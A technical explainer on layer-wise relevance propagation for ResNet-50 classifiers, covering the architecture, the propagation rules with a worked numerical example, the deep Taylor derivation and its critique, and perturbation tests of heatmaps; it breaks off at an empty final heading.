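# Layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50 image classifiers: how relevance is propagated and what the heatmaps show

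## What does LRP explain in a ResNet-50?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual decisions of a trained neural network. For an image classifier, it starts with the network's score for one class and divides that score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a signed share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method a few months before ResNet-50 appeared. ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier, and its shortcuts between layers make LRP harder to apply.

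A ResNet-50 turns a photograph into 1,000 numbers, called logits, one for each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The class with the highest logit is the network's prediction. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida et al., 2024) uses a photograph of a water ouzel, a small river bird, as its sample image. If the logit for "water ouzel" is, say, 14, LRP is meant to show how much of that 14 came from the bird, how much came from the water and stones around it, and whether any part of the picture lowered the logit.

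The share of a pixel is its relevance. A positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it, and all the relevances together should add up to the logit. LRP extends this requirement, called conservation, to every layer on the way down. If *f*(*x*) is the logit for image *x*, and *R* is the relevance of a neuron or pixel, then

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

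where *l* numbers the layers and *p* runs over the inputs.

A linear model's score is easy to divide among its inputs. As *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes, each input contributes its weight times its value, and the score is the sum of these products plus a constant. A deep network is not linear as a whole, so LRP works one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs according to what they contributed.

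Conservation alone does not determine the heatmap. If one input contributes +6 to a linear score and another contributes −4, the score is 2. Relevances of 6 and −4 add up to 2, but so do relevances of 1.2 and 0.8, which divide the score in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions. The second division treats the second input as evidence for the class when it is evidence against it. Bach and colleagues give a general version of this counterexample, and they define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. An image's LRP heatmap therefore depends on the choice of propagation rules, the formulas that distribute each neuron's relevance to its inputs.

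Relevance concerns the logit that the network produced, whereas a plain gradient measures how much that logit would change if a pixel changed slightly. Bach and colleagues point out that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there.

### The network from pixels to logits

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed ResNet-50 for images of 224×224 pixels with three color channels, which makes 150,528 input numbers. The layers come in this order:

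| Part | Output grid | Channels | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution, 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | none |
| Max pooling, 3×3 | 56×56 | 64 | none |
| 3 bottleneck blocks | 56×56 | 256 | 1 with a 1×1 convolution, 2 unchanged |
| 4 bottleneck blocks | 28×28 | 512 | 1 with a 1×1 convolution, 3 unchanged |
| 6 bottleneck blocks | 14×14 | 1,024 | 1 with a 1×1 convolution, 5 unchanged |
| 3 bottleneck blocks | 7×7 | 2,048 | 1 with a 1×1 convolution, 2 unchanged |
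| Average pooling | 1×1 | 2,048 | none |
| Linear layer | 1,000 logits | | none |

A convolution slides a small window over the image. At each position, it multiplies the values in the window, across all channels, by a fixed set of weights and sums the products. Each set of weights produces one output channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly a certain pattern is present at each place. The first convolution has 64 such sets and moves two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window and halves both dimensions again.

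Most convolutions feed into a ReLU, the function max(0, *x*), which replaces negative values with zero. The ReLU makes the network non-linear. Without ReLUs and max pooling, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum, and LRP would be unnecessary.

The 16 bottleneck blocks make up most of the network. In each block, the residual branch applies three convolutions: a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution, and another 1×1 convolution that increases the number again. In the first group of blocks, these convolutions output 64, 64 and 256 channels. A skip connection carries the block's input past all three, and the block adds the two results element by element and applies a ReLU. In 12 blocks, the skip connection copies the input unchanged. In the other four, the first of each group, the number of channels grows, so the skip connection uses a 1×1 convolution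 to match it. The 50 in ResNet-50 refers to the first convolution, the 48 convolutions in the residual branches and the linear layer, but not the four convolutions in the skip connections.

He and colleagues added these shortcuts because deeper networks were harder to train. Their plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the ImageNet validation images, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, the deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers passed their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. Skip connections make it easier to find, because the residual branch only has to output zero. With them, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, while that of the 18-layer network barely changed, at 27.88%. ResNet-50 reached 22.85% in the same kind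 of test.

The skip connections that help a ResNet-50 train also make it harder to explain. Each addition in the network joins two paths, the skip connection and the convolutional layers it bypasses, and LRP must divide the relevance between them as it propagates the score backwards.

Batch normalization is the other complication, and it follows every convolution in the network. During training it standardizes each channel with the mean and variance of the current batch of images. In a trained network those statistics are frozen. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, show that the layer then reduces to a fixed scale and a fixed shift for each channel:

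$$y = a\,x + c, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\varepsilon}}, \qquad c = \beta - a\,\mathrm{E}[x]$$

Here γ and β are numbers learned in training, E[*x*] and Var[*x*] are the frozen mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale is harmless in itself, but the shift *c* enters the sum whatever the image contains, so it belongs to no pixel. Bach and colleagues show that, under their basic rule, such a constant absorbs its share of a neuron's relevance. If a neuron's total is 10 and 2 of that comes from the constant, a fifth of the neuron's relevance never reaches the pixels. The missing part can be spread over the inputs afterwards, but without a correction of this kind the pixel relevances add up to the logit only approximately.

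The top of the network is much simpler. Average pooling replaces each of the 2,048 channels by its mean over the 7×7 grid, and the linear layer computes every logit as a weighted sum of those means plus a constant:

$$f_c(x) = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{q=1}^{49} a_{kq}$$

where *a* is the value of channel *k* in grid cell *q*, *w* is the weight of that channel for class *c*, and *b* is the constant. One can therefore read off exactly how much each of the 49 cells contributed to "water ouzel". But a cell stands for a patch of 32×32 pixels if one simply lays the grid over the photograph, and its value depends on a larger area than that. Everything finer has to come from the way relevance travels down through the 16 blocks.

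*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNets, a related family that also has short paths between distant layers but joins them differently. A ResNet adds a block's input to its output, whereas a DenseNet stacks the outputs of all earlier layers in a block as separate channels and feeds the whole stack to the next layer. In the ImageNet versions, each layer contributes 32 new channels. LRP doesn't have to divide relevance between two summed paths in a DenseNet, because each channel in the stack has a single origin. But many later layers take the same channel as input, so its relevance is the total of what comes back from all of them.

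### The score that LRP divides

ImageNet classifiers assign one label to each image. For this purpose a softmax function follows the linear layer and turns the logits *z* into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With a softmax, the probability of one class can rise only if others fall. This works badly for a photograph of a person on a bicycle, where both labels are correct. A multi-label classifier instead scores each class separately by passing its logit through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If the only two classes are "person" and "bicycle", with logits of 3 and 2, a softmax gives 73% and 27%, while two sigmoids give 95% and 88%, so both labels are kept. To make a ResNet-50 into a multi-label classifier, one gives its linear layer one output per label, applies a sigmoid to each output and trains the network to predict each label separately. The layers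 below keep their form, and LRP runs through them in the same way.

LRP usually begins at the logit, before either function. The gait study removes any final softmax first, and Bach and colleagues also left it out in their tests on handwritten digits. The reason is that a softmax probability depends on all the logits, so a pixel can raise the probability of "water ouzel" just by lowering another bird's logit.

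Explaining the logit has its own drawback in a softmax classifier. Adding 5 to all 1,000 logits changes no probability, yet it changes the total that LRP distributes. A class's logit also doesn't show how that class compares with its rivals. A patch of brown feathers that raises the logits of five bird species equally can be red in all five heatmaps, though it doesn't help decide between them. In a multi-label classifier, zero is a meaningful reference point because a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. Bach and colleagues originally framed the task in a similar way. Their classifiers for Pascal VOC photographs were not neural networks, but each one detected a single category regardless of what else was in the picture. A score above zero meant "present", and the relevances measured the distance from zero, the point of greatest uncertainty.

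In practice, the starting value varies. Otsuki and colleagues checked conservation on 100 ImageNet images, and their relevances add up to the predicted probability, not the logit. The example code in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), which presents the LRP library Zennit, starts with one at the chosen class and zero at all others. If the class has a positive logit, the choice hardly changes the heatmap. The standard rules divide relevance in proportions fixed by the image and the weights, so a different starting value multiplies every pixel's relevance by the same factor. But if the logit is negative, say −2, starting from +1 reverses every sign, so evidence for the class appears as evidence against it.

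### Drawing and reading the heatmap

LRP gives each input pixel three relevance values, one per color channel. The usual heatmap shows their sum, so values with opposite signs cancel. A pixel with +3 in the red channel, −3 in the blue and 0 in the green looks the same as a pixel with zero relevance in all three.

Bach and colleagues then scale the relevances of an image by dividing them all by the largest absolute value among them, so that every number lies between −1 and 1 and zero stays at zero. Stretching the colors from the lowest value to the highest would instead put the neutral color at an arbitrary relevance, and weak evidence against the class could look like weak evidence for it. In the common color scheme, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows for tissue images, red marks evidence for the class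 and blue marks evidence against it. Other schemes exist, so it helps to check the color scale before interpreting a heatmap. Bach and colleagues use a palette in which green means zero, and one of Zennit's palettes uses black for zero, blue for negative relevance, and red to yellow for positive.

Blue regions lowered the logit, and only the neutral color marks pixels with little or no net contribution to it. Each heatmap is for one class, so the same pixels can change color when the class changes. Bach and colleagues show this with a handwritten 4 that is open at the top. The blank gap at the top is strong positive evidence in the heatmap for "4" but counts against the class in the heatmap for "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there. The example also shows that relevance can lie outside the object, even on blank pixels.

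Scaling each image by its own maximum makes faint patterns visible but removes information about their strength. If the most relevant pixel has a relevance of 0.4 in one photograph and 0.004 in another, both become 1 after scaling and appear in the same deep red. Bach and colleagues note that this procedure assumes that at least one of the classes is in the picture. If none is, a few pixels that would otherwise pass for noise can dominate the heatmap. They suggest dividing a whole set of images by one common maximum, which preserves the differences in magnitude, and found this more appropriate for showing how the classifier decides. This works only if the starting values reflect those differences. If LRP starts from one for every image, as in the Zennit example, it distributes the same total relevance for a hesitant prediction as for a confident one, and changing the color scale cannot recover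 the difference.

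## How does LRP divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs?

The simplest propagation rule treats each neuron like a small linear model and divides its relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. Let $a_i$ be the output, or activation, of neuron *i* in one layer, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the next layer, and $b_j$ a constant, the bias of neuron *j*. When the network classifies an image, it computes

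$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

The basic rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, reuses these numbers on the way back:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Neuron *j* sends a part of its relevance to each of its inputs. An input usually feeds many neurons, so its relevance is the sum of the parts it receives from them.

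The contribution $z_{ij}$ combines activation and weight because a feature should count as relevant only if it is present in the image and the classifier reacts to it (*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, 2016).

A small example makes it easier to compare the rules. Take a neuron with three inputs, whose activations are 1, 0.5 and 1 and whose weights are 2, −2 and 0.5, and leave out the bias for now. The contributions are 2, −1 and 0.5, and they add up to 1.5. Suppose the neuron's relevance is also 1.5. The basic rule then gives the inputs 2, −1 and 0.5, so each input's relevance equals its contribution. The other rules divide the same 1.5 differently:

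| Rule | Setting | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Epsilon | ε = 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| Alpha-beta | α = 1, β = 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Alpha-beta | α = 2, β = −1 | 2.4 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Gamma | γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.375 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Flat | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| z-B | inputs from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

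Only the epsilon rule fails to conserve relevance here. With a bias, most of the others can fail too.

### Epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma

The basic rule divides by $z_j$, which causes trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution in the example were −0.9, the total would be only 0.1, and a relevance of 1.5 would turn into 30, −15 and −13.5. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

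$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With ε = 0.5, the near-cancelling neuron passes on 5, −2.5 and −2.25, a total of 0.25, so the stabilizer absorbs five sixths of its relevance. The neuron in the original example loses only a quarter, or 0.375. The proportions among one neuron's inputs stay the same, but neurons with a small total have less influence on the layer below. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe the effect as damping weak and noisy contributions. However, relevance is no longer conserved, and a very large ε absorbs all of it.

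The alpha-beta rule, also from the 2015 paper, avoids this loss by dividing relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

$$R_i = \alpha \sum_j R_j\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} \;+\; \beta \sum_j R_j\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, $z_{ij}^-$ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums. In the example, the sums are 2.5 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the two inputs with positive contributions share all the relevance and the input with a negative contribution gets none. With α = 2 and β = −1, the first two share a relevance of 3 and the other gets −1.5. Many papers call the second setting "alpha 2, beta 1" and put the minus sign in the formula instead.

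Evidence against the class keeps its negative sign only if β is negative. Bach and colleagues illustrate their rule with α = β = ½, which would give the three inputs relevances of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.15. The second input would then have the largest positive relevance, even though it lowered the neuron's total.

Without a bias, the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance as long as a neuron has contributions of both signs. If it has only positive ones, the fraction for negative contributions is 0/0, and software that sets this fraction to zero passes on twice the neuron's relevance when α = 2. The rule also assumes that the neuron's total is positive, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that a negative logit can reverse the sign of all the relevance below it. For example, if a logit of −2 is the sum of contributions of 1 and −3, the basic rule returns 1 and −3, but the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and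 β = 0 assigns the whole −2 to the input that raised the logit.

The gamma rule is a compromise between these two approaches. It comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview of the method. It strengthens positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j$$

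where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the contributions in the example become 4, −1 and 1, and the relevances are 1.5, −0.375 and 0.375. Negative evidence remains visible but counts for less. At γ = 0 the formula is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

For a neuron with a positive total, strengthening the positive weights also moves the denominator away from zero. The near-cancelling neuron sent out 30, −15 and −13.5 under the basic rule, but with γ = 1 it sends about 2.86, −0.71 and −0.64. These amounts still add up to the neuron's relevance. The formula assumes activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU, because a negative activation turns a positive weight into a negative contribution.

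### Rules for the pixels

Pixel values need different treatment because most networks receive them normalized, with the average color of the training images subtracted. Zero therefore represents the average color rather than the absence of input. Under every rule so far, a pixel of exactly that color contributes zero, even if the network depends on that color being there.

The z-B rule takes the range of possible pixel values into account. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, introduced it for inputs with a lowest value $l_i$, zero or below, and a highest value $h_i$, zero or above:

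$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(a_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\,R_j$$

The rule compares each pixel with the value that would make its contribution to the neuron smallest, which is the lowest possible value if the weight is positive and the highest if it is negative. If the three inputs in the example are pixels between −1 and 1, the numerators are 4, 1 and 1, and the relevances are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The second pixel lowered the neuron's total, but it could have lowered it more, so its relevance is positive. The fractions are never negative and add up to one, so the rule conserves relevance and preserves its sign.

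The flat rule ignores both pixels and weights. If neuron *j* has $n_j$ inputs, each receives the same share:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\,R_j$$

where the sum runs over the neurons that take *i* as an input. This too conserves relevance. In a ResNet-50, each neuron of the first convolution would spread its relevance evenly over a 7×7 window in three color channels, or 147 values. The heatmap then shows where the relevant neurons looked, without fine detail inside the windows. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, adding a constant to the inputs does not affect this division, and people have used the rule in the input layer or the first few layers. It does not suit fully connected layers, where every neuron has the same inputs. There, each input would end up with the same relevance.

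### Biases, ReLUs and pooling

Under the basic rule, a neuron's bias absorbs relevance in the same way as the shift in batch normalization. Bach and colleagues give a formula for what the inputs together receive:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

If the neuron in the example has a bias of 0.5 and its relevance stays at 1.5, the total rises to 2. The inputs get 1.5, −0.75 and 0.375, as they did with ε = 0.5, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.375. With a bias of −0.5, the total falls to 1 and the inputs get 3, −1.5 and 0.75, which add up to 0.75 more than the neuron's relevance. The pixel relevances can therefore add up to more or less than the logit.

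The positive bias absorbed 0.375 units of relevance. Spreading this evenly over the three inputs restores conservation, but the 0.125 added to each does not reflect that input's contribution to the neuron's activation.

The other rules each treat the bias differently. With α = 1 and β = 0, a positive bias receives a share of the relevance along with the positive contributions, while a negative bias has no effect. In the example, a bias of 0.5 leaves the inputs with relevances of 1, 0 and 0.25. The flat rule considers only the inputs, so no relevance goes to the bias. In *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a programming guide to LRP last updated in 2019, the gamma rule strengthens a positive bias along with the positive weights and keeps the bias in the denominator. The guide's z-B code for a small digit classifier omits the bias, so the layer that uses this rule conserves relevance.

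The ReLU needs no rule of its own, because it has one input and one output and passes relevance through unchanged. Bach and colleagues point out that an activation function affects how much relevance a neuron receives from later layers, but not how the neuron divides it. A neuron that the ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it receives no relevance under the basic, epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules.

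Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights, so the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the activations in the window. There are two approaches to max pooling. Bach and colleagues treat it as the limit of a series of generalized means that give large values more and more weight, so the largest activation receives all the relevance. Montavon's guide instead treats max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass. For a window with activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the largest receives all of the relevance under the first approach and three quarters under the second. In a ResNet-50, the max pooling windows overlap, so one activation can receive relevance from up to four windows.

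### Why the basic rule reproduces the gradient

Applied to every layer of a ReLU network, the basic rule gives each pixel its value times the gradient of the logit at that pixel. To see why, divide each neuron's relevance by its activation and call the result $c_j = R_j / a_j$. An active neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the basic rule becomes

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j} = a_i \sum_{j\,\text{active}} w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad c_i = \sum_{j\,\text{active}} w_{ij}\,c_j$$

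Inactive neurons drop out because they have no relevance. The last formula is also the chain rule for the gradient: the effect of $a_i$ on the logit is the sum of its effects through all the active neurons it feeds. At the top, the relevance of the logit is the logit itself, so *c* starts at 1, as the gradient does. The two therefore agree at every layer, and for each input value $x_p$ of the image

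$$R_p = x_p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}$$

If the example neuron were the whole network, its gradient would be the weights 2, −2 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the inputs gives 2, −1 and 0.5 again. The argument also holds with biases, because $z_j$ includes them. It holds with max pooling if the largest activation takes all the relevance, but not if LRP treats the max-pooling layer as average pooling.

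*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) traces this result to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. Kohlbrenner and colleagues add that using a small ε in every layer gives nearly the same heatmap.

Because of this equivalence, noise in the gradient also appears in the basic rule's relevance scores. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same neurons are active and jumps when a neuron switches on or off. In the worst case, the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth. A tiny change to a photograph can then change the gradient at many pixels while the logit hardly changes. Researchers call this gradient shattering. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that the basic rule works well in shallow networks but produces overly complex heatmaps in deeper ones such as VGG-16, a classifier with 16 weighted layers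 and no skip connections.

The example neuron also helps explain the noise. It has 1.5 units of relevance, but under the basic rule it sends out 2.5 positive units and 1 negative unit. The closer the positive and negative contributions come to cancelling, the larger these amounts are relative to the neuron's own relevance. Over many layers, this effect can build up into a heatmap where strong red and strong blue pixels lie side by side and add up to a modest logit. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 prevents this build-up because a neuron with positive relevance then sends out only positive relevance. The resulting heatmaps are smoother, but they omit evidence against the class and can look much the same for different classes.

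### The deep Taylor derivation

The 2015 paper gave little reason to prefer one rule to another. Montavon and colleagues call the choice of rules up to then mainly heuristic, and they set out to derive rules from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function by its value and slope at a nearby point. They look for a root point, an image $\tilde{x}$ similar to *x* for which the class score is zero. In their illustration, *x* shows a building and $\tilde{x}$ is the same picture with the building blurred. If the score is close to linear between the two images, then

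$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

and each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. The surroundings are the same in both images, so they get none.

Finding a good root point for a whole network takes a lot of computation, and the search may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore treats each neuron's relevance as a small function of its inputs and finds a root for that function. For inputs that come from a ReLU, the method starts at the actual activations and lowers those with positive weights by the same fraction until the neuron's total reaches zero. In the example, the first and third activations fall by 60%, from 1 to 0.4, so the contributions become 0.8, −1 and 0.2, which sum to zero. Multiplying each change by its weight gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the first input, zero for the second, which did not change, and 0.6 ×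 0.5 = 0.3 for the third. These are the relevances for α = 1 and β = 0, and the general calculation always gives that rule.

Other paths give other rules. Moving pixels toward their least favorable values gives the z-B rule. Taking the shortest path, with no limits on the inputs, gives the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. In the example, the w² rule would give the first two inputs about 0.73 each and the third about 0.05.

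The derivation requires activations to be zero or positive and biases to be zero or negative, so that setting all inputs to zero also sets the neuron to zero. For networks with more than one layer, it also requires a neuron's relevance to be its activation times a positive factor that stays roughly constant as the activations change. Montavon and colleagues show that this form carries over from one layer to the next if every layer except the first uses the positive-only rule, though treating the factor as constant is an approximation. They also want heatmaps to be conservative and never negative, which amounts to assuming that the network found no evidence against the class.

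Many trained networks do not meet the condition on biases. When Montavon and colleagues applied the method to two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, they treated positive biases as extra neurons that could receive relevance. The heatmaps covered whole objects, including both frogs in a picture of two. Montavon and colleagues judged these heatmaps by eye, but they checked conservation and sign on much smaller networks trained to find a handwritten digit next to a distracting one. In those networks, the pixel relevances added up to the output and were never negative, as the theory predicts.

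Sixt and Landgraf dispute the derivation. In a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear piece as the input, and they prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region where the root point may lie. The condition on biases does not solve the problem either. If all biases are −1, the network's output for an all-zero input is zero, but its gradient there is also zero, so that input lies in a different linear piece from any image with a positive score.

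Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the usual rules satisfy the condition. They computed the root points implied by four rules for 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with random weights and ten input values, then compared the gradients at each input and its root. Every rule, including the positive-only one, produced some roots where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input. Some roots left the network's output unchanged, so they could not explain it. These results disprove a general guarantee, but a test on such a small, untrained network doesn't measure how often the condition fails in a ResNet-50. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they have many more linear pieces.

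Their other objection applies even if all the roots are valid. If the root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root, which is close to the method it was meant to improve on. If the roots move with the input, the result also depends on how they move, and a suitable choice of that movement can produce any heatmap. Montavon and colleagues had themselves noted that conservation and positivity allow many different heatmaps, including one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels.

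The criticism does not affect the arithmetic of the rules. The positive-only rule still conserves relevance when there are no positive biases, however it was derived. But the theory does not guarantee that the rule's heatmaps are correct, so any rule has to be justified by tests on actual networks.

### Four steps for any linear layer

In practice, a program does not need to calculate the individual messages between neurons. Montavon's guide covers the basic, epsilon and gamma rules with one procedure. Let ρ be the change that a rule makes to the weights, which is $\rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+$ for the gamma rule and no change for the other two. The bias, transformed in the same way, belongs to the sum in the first step:

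$$\begin{aligned}
z_j &= \varepsilon + \sum_i a_i\,\rho(w_{ij}) + \rho(b_j) && \text{(1)}\\
s_j &= R_j / z_j && \text{(2)}\\
c_i &= \sum_j \rho(w_{ij})\,s_j && \text{(3)}\\
R_i &= a_i\,c_i && \text{(4)}
\end{aligned}$$

In the example with γ = 1 and ε = 0, the changed weights are 4, −2 and 1. Step 1 gives 4, and step 2 gives 1.5/4 = 0.375. Step 3 multiplies this by the changed weights to get 1.5, −0.75 and 0.375. Step 4 multiplies these products by the activations 1, 0.5 and 1 to get 1.5, −0.375 and 0.375, as in the table.

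In a convolution, the same weights recur at every position, and writing out the sum in step 3 would be tedious. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, can do it instead. If *s* counts as a constant, then

$$c_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial a_i} \sum_j z_j(a)\,s_j$$

because the derivative of $z_j$ with respect to $a_i$ is just the changed weight. The program copies the layer, changes the copy's weights, runs the stored activations through it, divides the relevance by the output and asks for one gradient. The same code works for convolutions, fully connected layers and average pooling. At a ReLU, it copies the relevance from one side to the other.

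The guide applies this to VGG-16 and a photograph of a castle. It starts from the castle logit of 11.029 and changes γ and ε with depth. It sets ε relative to the typical size of the totals in each layer, so the same setting works for layers with large and small activations.

The z-B rule at the pixels takes three forward passes: one with the image and the original weights, one with the lowest pixel values and only the positive weights, and one with the highest pixel values and only the negative weights. Subtracting the second and third results from the first gives the denominator. The lowest and highest values have to be normalized in the same way as the image. With the normalization in the guide, red values from 0 to 1 become values from about −2.12 to 2.25, and the limits for green and blue are slightly different.

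## How is a heatmap tested?

Theory does not settle which propagation rule is right, so researchers test the heatmaps. Because nobody knows the correct share of a "water ouzel" logit to assign to each pixel, every test measures a substitute, such as how much relevance falls on the bird or how far the logit drops when the most relevant pixels are removed.

Human judgment cannot establish whether a heatmap is correct either. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, argue that a heatmap should show what the classifier uses, even where a person would look elsewhere. A heatmap that looks wrong may therefore accurately show how a bad classifier works. For example, if the training data contain no 3s, the classifier cannot have learned that the missing strokes on the left distinguish a 3 from an 8.

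### Removing and adding pixels

Pixel flipping comes from the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. It changes an image's pixels one by one, starting with those the heatmap marks as most relevant, and records the class score after each change. If the classifier relies on those pixels, the score should fall quickly.

Samek and colleagues extended the test to color photographs by replacing small regions instead of single pixels. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after the *k* most relevant regions have gone. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the score:

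$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \left\langle \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

where *L* is the number of steps and the angle brackets stand for an average over all test images. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They filled regions of 9×9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 steps, when 15.7% of the image was gone. For comparison, they also removed regions in random order.

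Deletion and insertion scores are close relatives of AOPC. They use the class probability $p_c$ and measure the area under its curve, which is roughly its average over the steps:

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} p_c(x^{(k)}), \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} p_c(\tilde{x}^{(k)})$$

Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image $\tilde{x}^{(0)}$ and, at each step, restores the most relevant pixels still missing. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

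Suppose an image has only three regions and the network gives its class a probability of 0.8. Removing the regions in order of relevance lowers this to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The deletion score is 0.375 and the AOPC, computed from the same probabilities, is 0.425. The two always add up to the original probability, so they rank the heatmaps of one network identically if the steps and replacement values are the same. If removing the regions in reverse order gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the AOPC is only 0.275. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) builds on this comparison by comparing a heatmap's score with its inverse's score rather than a random map's.

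All these scores depend only on the order of the pixels. Squaring every relevance in a heatmap without negative values would change its colors and break conservation, but leave its AOPC unchanged. Faithfulness correlation also depends on the size of the relevances. It replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the sum of their relevances with the change in the output. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) found these correlations so low on Pascal VOC photographs that the team enlarged the perturbations. Even then, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were only 0.03 to 0.04.

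A more serious weakness is that removing pixels creates images unlike the training data. A square of colored noise on a bird's head hides the head, but it also adds sharp edges and a texture absent from the training data. Either change could lower the score. Samek and colleagues deliberately chose random values to treat all regions alike and to include such unnatural images in the test. Their random-order baseline contains the same noise, so comparing against it removes part of the problem, but not all of it if noise disturbs the network more in some places than in others.

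Other replacements also have problems. A black patch removes little from a black cat, and a blurred patch, which Pahde and colleagues used, may leave enough color to recognize the sky. Quantus, an open-source toolbox with more than 35 measures of heatmap quality, also offers a test that fills the gaps with noisy estimates. Its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* warns that pixel flipping is likely to be sensitive to the replacement value, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) studies how such choices affect explanation measures. An AOPC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement, the region size and the number of steps.

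The test result also depends on the photographs. Samek and colleagues found that heatmaps had a smaller advantage over random order on two collections of scenes than on ImageNet. They suggest that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so even a random choice of regions removes some of it.

### Relevance inside the object

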